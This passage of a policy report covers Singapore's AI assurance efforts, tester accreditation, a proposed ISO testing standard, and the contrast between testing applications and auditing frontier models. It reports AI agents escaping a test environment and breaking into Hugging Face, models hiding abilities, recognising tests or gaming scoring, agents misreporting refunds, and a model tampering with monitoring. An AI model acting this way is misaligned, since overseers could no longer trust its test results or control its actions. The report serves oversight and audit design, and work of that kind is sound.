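Accreditation applies to the tester and does not certify any application. Ng stressed that it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, because the Foundation recognises specific competencies. A buyer should therefore check that a firm's accreditation covers the test it needs. Even a test within that scope does not guarantee that the application is safe. The Foundation excludes risks that emerge later, changes made after the test, differences between deployments, and problems in connections to other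 companies' systems. It leaves the buyer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The proposed international standard

In April 2026, more than 250 experts from over 35 national standards bodies met in Singapore for a session of the international committee on AI standards. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that Singapore had "put forward a new international standard", ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI, though its subtitle more accurately calls it a proposed standard.

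In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a technical specification under development at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered the project. A working group had prepared a draft. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects not yet settled enough for a full international standard. This one covers systems that take text and produce text, so it would not cover the voicebot for training medical students that Knovel tested in the Sandbox.

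The proposed specification should make test methods easier to compare, but it won't supply the missing pass mark. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body BSI's copy of the proposal, says the specification will describe what a good assessment must address without fixing details such as a minimum number of prompts. It will cover red-teaming through prompts but not other attacks, such as tampering with a model's training data. Two testers could therefore follow the specification and still reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

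Common criteria could also come from outside ISO. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into open specifications and testing criteria for AI.

### Influence outside Singapore

The ISO project is the best evidence that Singapore's work on testing has had an effect abroad, because an international committee has taken up Singapore's proposal. It is less clear how much of the content comes from the pilot. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore describe the document as building on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox. The proposal mentions Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as examples of testing tools, and cites a Japanese guide to red-teaming and joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes. It does not mention the pilot or the Starter Kit.

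Singapore has also worked directly with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two countries mapped the AI Verify framework onto the institute's guidance for generative AI, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *News*, so that companies operating in both countries can more easily meet their obligations. This cooperation is documented, but it concerns a self-assessment framework that predates the pilot.

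Other signs of influence abroad are weaker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the Sandbox in its catalogue of AI policies, but OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that a national contact point submitted the entry. Andrews called the Sandbox a "potential blueprint" for other countries. Foreign companies have taken part, but none of this amounts to another government adopting Singapore's approach.

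### What an outsider can conclude from a test

A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot can learn from the seller's Sandbox case study who tested the chatbot, for which risks and by what methods. It can't learn how often the chatbot failed, because the results stay with the deployer and the tester. IMDA runs no tests itself, and neither IMDA nor the Foundation gives the chatbot regulatory approval.

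The hospital can still ask the seller for the full report. It should find out:

- which version the tester examined, and what has changed since
- who chose the risks, and which ones they left out
- what the thresholds were before the test, and whether anyone changed them
- how many cases the tester ran, how many failed and how serious the worst failures were
- how the tester checked any automated scoring
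- who paid for the test

If the seller refuses, the hospital knows only that a test took place. An ordinary chatbot user is worse off, with no contract to negotiate and little chance of seeing the report.

Regulators can observe the Sandbox to inform their own rules, but participants can decline to involve them. Regulators receive test results only if the deployer or tester asks to share them and the regulator agrees. Even regulators who take part are not expected to give the deployer certainty about compliance. Regulators can therefore learn how testing works without finding out whether a particular product is acceptable.

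A graded result would give buyers more information than a bare pass. Resaro and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have proposed a five-level scale for each aspect of quality, meant for decision-makers without technical training, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. The scale would help buyers only if the deployer disclosed the grades and the tester explained what each level meant.

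### Who chooses and pays the tester

Researchers who study AI auditing often warn that, as in financial auditing, a client that chooses and pays its auditor can reward a lenient one. Even without asking for a good result, the client can keep an awkward risk out of the scope or hire another firm next time, and a tester that needs repeat business knows this. In the Sandbox, the deployer chooses the tester and may pay it. The partial funding the organisers were planning would not remove this conflict of interest, because the money would go to the deployer.

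A deployer that mainly wants to improve its product gains little from a flattering report that nobody else sees, and a fault that the tester misses may seriously harm the deployer later. The manufacturer in the pilot was better off learning from Vulcan than from a customer that its chatbot revealed commission rates. Confidentiality also helps to bring in participants, whose case studies have taught others how to test.

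The reply is much weaker once deployers use test results to win business, as Teo hopes they will, because a deployer then benefits from a favourable report even if the test was too easy. The independence of testers therefore matters more as the assurance market becomes more successful.

Accreditation only partly solves this. It can keep incompetent firms out, and a firm that risks losing its accreditation has a reason to be careful. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, the testing firm formerly called Fairly AI, expected accreditation to show "that we are competent, there is independence". But the published criteria don't mention independence or set rules about who pays the tester, what else it sells to the client or how much of its income the client provides. The Foundation could look for lenient testing when a firm applies for renewal, but it would need to see confidential results to do this well.

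The first five firms also have close ties to the programme. All five tested applications in the pilot, and four carried out nine of the 13 newer tests in the Sandbox. IMDA thanks AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan for supporting the development of the Starter Kit, which the Foundation uses to judge testers, and lists Resaro among the Foundation's premier members. Nothing suggests that these ties influenced the decisions, and in such a young market the most experienced firms will naturally have helped write the guidance. The Foundation could still make its decisions easier to trust by publishing how it assessed each firm and handled these ties.

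### How Britain approaches third-party assurance

The British government also wants a market for third-party AI assurance. According to UKAS, the national accreditation body, the Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of 3 September 2025 commits the government to professionalising the field, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and launching an innovation fund. UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It reports that BSI was the first to receive this accreditation.

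Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 gives customers a common standard for judging how suppliers manage AI. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund period. Singapore's pilot addressed this problem by testing the products themselves. The two approaches complement each other, and Singapore uses both; Enterprise Singapore runs a national programme for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who has seen a supplier's certificate and Sandbox case study still needs the test results to know how well the product works.

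## Testing applications and evaluating frontier models

A buyer who obtains the full results of an application test has learned about one product, but not much about the model underneath it. Other organisations evaluate the models themselves, especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The two kinds of testing differ in most practical respects:

| | Application testing | Frontier evaluation |
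|---|---|---|
| Object | One product, with its instructions, documents, filters and tools | A model, often in several versions, and sometimes the company that built it |
| Question | Does the product do its job well enough for its users? | Could the model cause or enable serious harm, whatever product it ends up in? |
| Access | The product as users see it, and preferably its intermediate steps | The model without its safeguards, and preferably its inner workings and the developer's records |
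| Who tests | Mostly commercial testing firms | Developers, specialist non-profits and government institutes |
| Who acts on the result | The deployer, which can fix, restrict or withdraw the product | The developer, which can add safeguards, limit access or delay the release |

### The case for testing applications

People mostly use AI through applications, so they encounter its faults there. Singapore AISI points out that the same weakness also does different harm in different products. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it hasn't. What counts as harmful content also depends on the product. For a bare model it mostly means content such as violence and crime, while a bank's assistant must also avoid breaking financial rules and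 the bank's own policies.

Developers often compare models on public benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Singapore AISI warns that a model that scores near the top of these benchmarks can still fail once a company adds its own data and filters or lets users hold long conversations. For a tool that writes medical notes, it recommends testing with summaries of real consultations instead of multiple-choice questions.

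This tailoring makes application tests hard to compare. Two tests may use different questions and thresholds, whereas a benchmark score means the same thing for every model. Singapore AISI lists comparing such tests as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of rigorous benchmarks for fields such as health care and law.

### The case for evaluating frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company gave access only to a limited group of firms. Someone testing an airport chatbot would have no reason to look for the ability to find such flaws, and the chatbot's filters might hide it. An attacker who used the model directly would not face those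 filters.

Biological weapons raise the same problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Deployers also can't test models that a developer uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). Deployers could not have prevented this by testing their own products.

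Deception is another reason to look beyond the product. A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers can't easily distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that hides it. Evaluators who can read the model's written reasoning have a better chance of telling the two apart, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

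Finally, a flaw in a model can reach every product that uses it. Suppose 50 companies use the same model, and it makes a dangerous error on one question in 10,000. If each company tests its product with 300 random questions, each has a 3% chance of seeing the error. There is a 78% chance that at least one company will see it, but if that company keeps its results confidential, as in the Sandbox, the other 49 may never find out. If the model's developer finds the flaw, it can fix it for all 50.

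### What a frontier audit would require

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a think tank called AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier developers. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage said that start-ups or existing accounting and testing firms could carry out the audits.

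The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and each level adds to the access of the one before:

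| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training records; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
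| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; training data; any process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer, and the second level before long for the most advanced ones. When they wrote, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but they thought both might become possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

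The cost estimates for frontier audits come with a caveat that they are very uncertain, but these audits would clearly cost far more than the pilot's tests, many of which took 50 to 100 hours of staff time. Even at $300 an hour, 100 hours would cost $30,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for an audit.

Evaluators have often had much less access than the proposal would give them. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI security institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it also creates risks. An evaluator may need a version of the model that never refuses a request, and a criminal could misuse it if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage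 this risk with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised work on site.

Some developers have gone further. Anthropic is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to an announcement listed with Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office*. But developers grant pre-release access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) notes, so evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. The audit proposal would reduce this dependence at its third level by requiring someone other than the audited company to pay.

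### Whether the two positions conflict

The AI Verify Foundation considers work on model safety necessary but not sufficient. Frontier auditors can agree, and Brundage and colleagues make much the same argument when they warn that safe components can add up to an unsafe whole. Both groups think a model's test score can't settle whether a product is safe. The pilot's testers examine the product built around the model, and frontier auditors also examine the company behind it.

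A hospital that uses a chatbot benefits from both application testing and frontier evaluation. It needs its own test to find out whether the chatbot's advice on doses follows the hospital's guidelines, since a frontier evaluation won't show that. But the hospital's test won't show whether thieves could steal the model from its developer and run it without safeguards.

The disagreement is mainly about priorities. The AI Verify Foundation says that "a shift is required" from the safety of models to the reliability of applications, because products in hospitals and banks have to meet a higher standard than general-purpose models. This argument is convincing for accuracy, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong answer to a trivia question, but much less convincing for rare, catastrophic harms. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is unacceptable even if every hospital product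 built on it works perfectly.

In *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, Galvez (2026) sees companies moving from abstract model risks to oversight of AI in use. The Sandbox's projects fit that description, but model risks can also be concrete, as when a developer's own tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Application testing and frontier model evaluation may not have to compete for money. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while firms that test applications can charge deployers. Skilled testers are probably harder to share, especially now that both kinds of work involve agents.

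### How agents and updates blur the line

An airline chatbot that only answers questions needs little frontier evaluation of its own. If the airline lets it issue refunds and change bookings, the tester has to check some of the same things a frontier evaluator would, such as whether the agent stays within its permissions and truthfully reports what it has done. Singapore AISI recommends measuring whether an agent's actions match its claims about them.

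Frontier evaluators, in turn, have to build something like an application, because what a model can do depends on its tools. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that works through many steps. Good controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying tendencies.

Updates cause a different problem, because many deployers use a model hosted by its developer, who may change it without telling them. The product then behaves differently although the deployer has changed nothing. Even if the model stays the same, a new filter, search source or set of instructions can alter the results. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when an assumption no longer holds.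 An application tester could do the same by recording the model version, instructions and filters.

The deployer can also keep the test questions and rerun them after each change. It should compare the answers one by one, because the totals can mislead. Suppose a chatbot makes six more errors on the same 300 questions after an update. If six right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided less than 2% of the time. But if ten answers got worse and four got better, chance would produce a result at least that bad about 9% of the time, so the deployer should run more tests before concluding that the update made the chatbot worse.

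### Why test results may not carry over to real use

Tests before release don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". One reason is that a model may solve a difficult problem and fail an easier one, so success on a test is weaker evidence of ability on other tasks than it would be for a person. New abilities can also emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand little about how models work internally.

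Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the scoring. A clean test result puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate only if the product behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. If the model recognises the test and behaves better, another 10,000 similar questions won't reveal the problem.

Application testers face this difficulty too, since their products contain the same models. But they know what the product is for, so they can make the test closely resemble its actual use. Singapore AISI recommends testing through the same kind of connection that users have, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolated from live systems. The deployer can monitor the product after launch and correct what the test missed. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a frontier evaluation when the first failure could be a disaster.

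### Singapore's tests with other countries

Singapore works on both kinds of testing. Its AI safety institute belongs to an international network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2025, while co-leading the network's work on testing, Singapore released a joint report with Japan on an exercise that tested whether LLM safeguards work in languages other than English, since developers mostly train and test in English.

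According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), experts from the network ran tests in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tests covered five categories of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

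Ten languages and five categories make 50 combinations. Each would need 300 random prompts to show a failure rate below about 1%, assuming the model fails none of them. That comes to 15,000 prompts per model, and people who know the languages would have to check the prompts and many of the answers. Few institutes could do this alone, which is a good reason to share the work.

A joint exercise can find safeguards that are weak in a particular language before they affect many products. It can't replace a test like Vulcan's Mandarin test of the manufacturer's chatbot, because only testing the chatbot itself could show that it had commission rates to reveal.

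IMDA had also run a red-teaming challenge in November 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation. More than 50 participants from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific looked for cultural stereotypes in four models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. They compared the models' behaviour in English and in other languages. IMDA planned to use the data for benchmarks and automated tests.

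Singapore and South Korea later tested agents together, exploring how to build a realistic test environment, including the agent's tools and memory, without affecting live systems. Application testers had been saying that a good evaluation reflects the setting in which people will use the system, and the network's directors stressed the same point when they met in San Diego in December 2025, according to Singapore AISI.

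### What Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to

Singapore needs the cooperation of developers to evaluate their newest models. On 12 June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding that covers AI safety and security research, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, according to Malay Mail (2026). TechNode Global reports that the research includes work on agents and on evaluation methods and tools.

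The two sides therefore agreed to work out how access should happen, but Microsoft did not promise IMDA a particular model by a particular date. Microsoft is also not a leading frontier developer, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. IMDA told Lee that Microsoft has its own language model and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. But selling access to another company's model presumably doesn't entitle Microsoft to show IMDA that model's inner workings.

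Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October, pledging technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. The agreement also covers training and responsible adoption. Koh reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

Other countries have obtained more. Anthropic agreed with Australia to share its findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations with the country's AI safety institute. Its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes have included early access to models. Without such access, Singapore's institute can examine a model only after release, too late to influence the decision to release it.

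Singapore also invests in Anthropic and uses its products. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nothing suggests that these ties have affected any evaluation, but a government that evaluates a company it invests in and buys from should publish its methods and results where it can.

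In addition to Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic, MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) announced a partnership with Google in May, mainly about using AI in public services and business and preparing workers for it.

None of these companies can guarantee access on its own. After a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a member of parliament asked how Singapore would keep up. MDDI (2026) replied in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore should be "realistic" and make the most of the models it can use, which are good enough for most purposes. Singapore needs only the deployer's consent to test applications built on those models, but its evaluations of the newest models depend on decisions by the US government and the companies that develop them.
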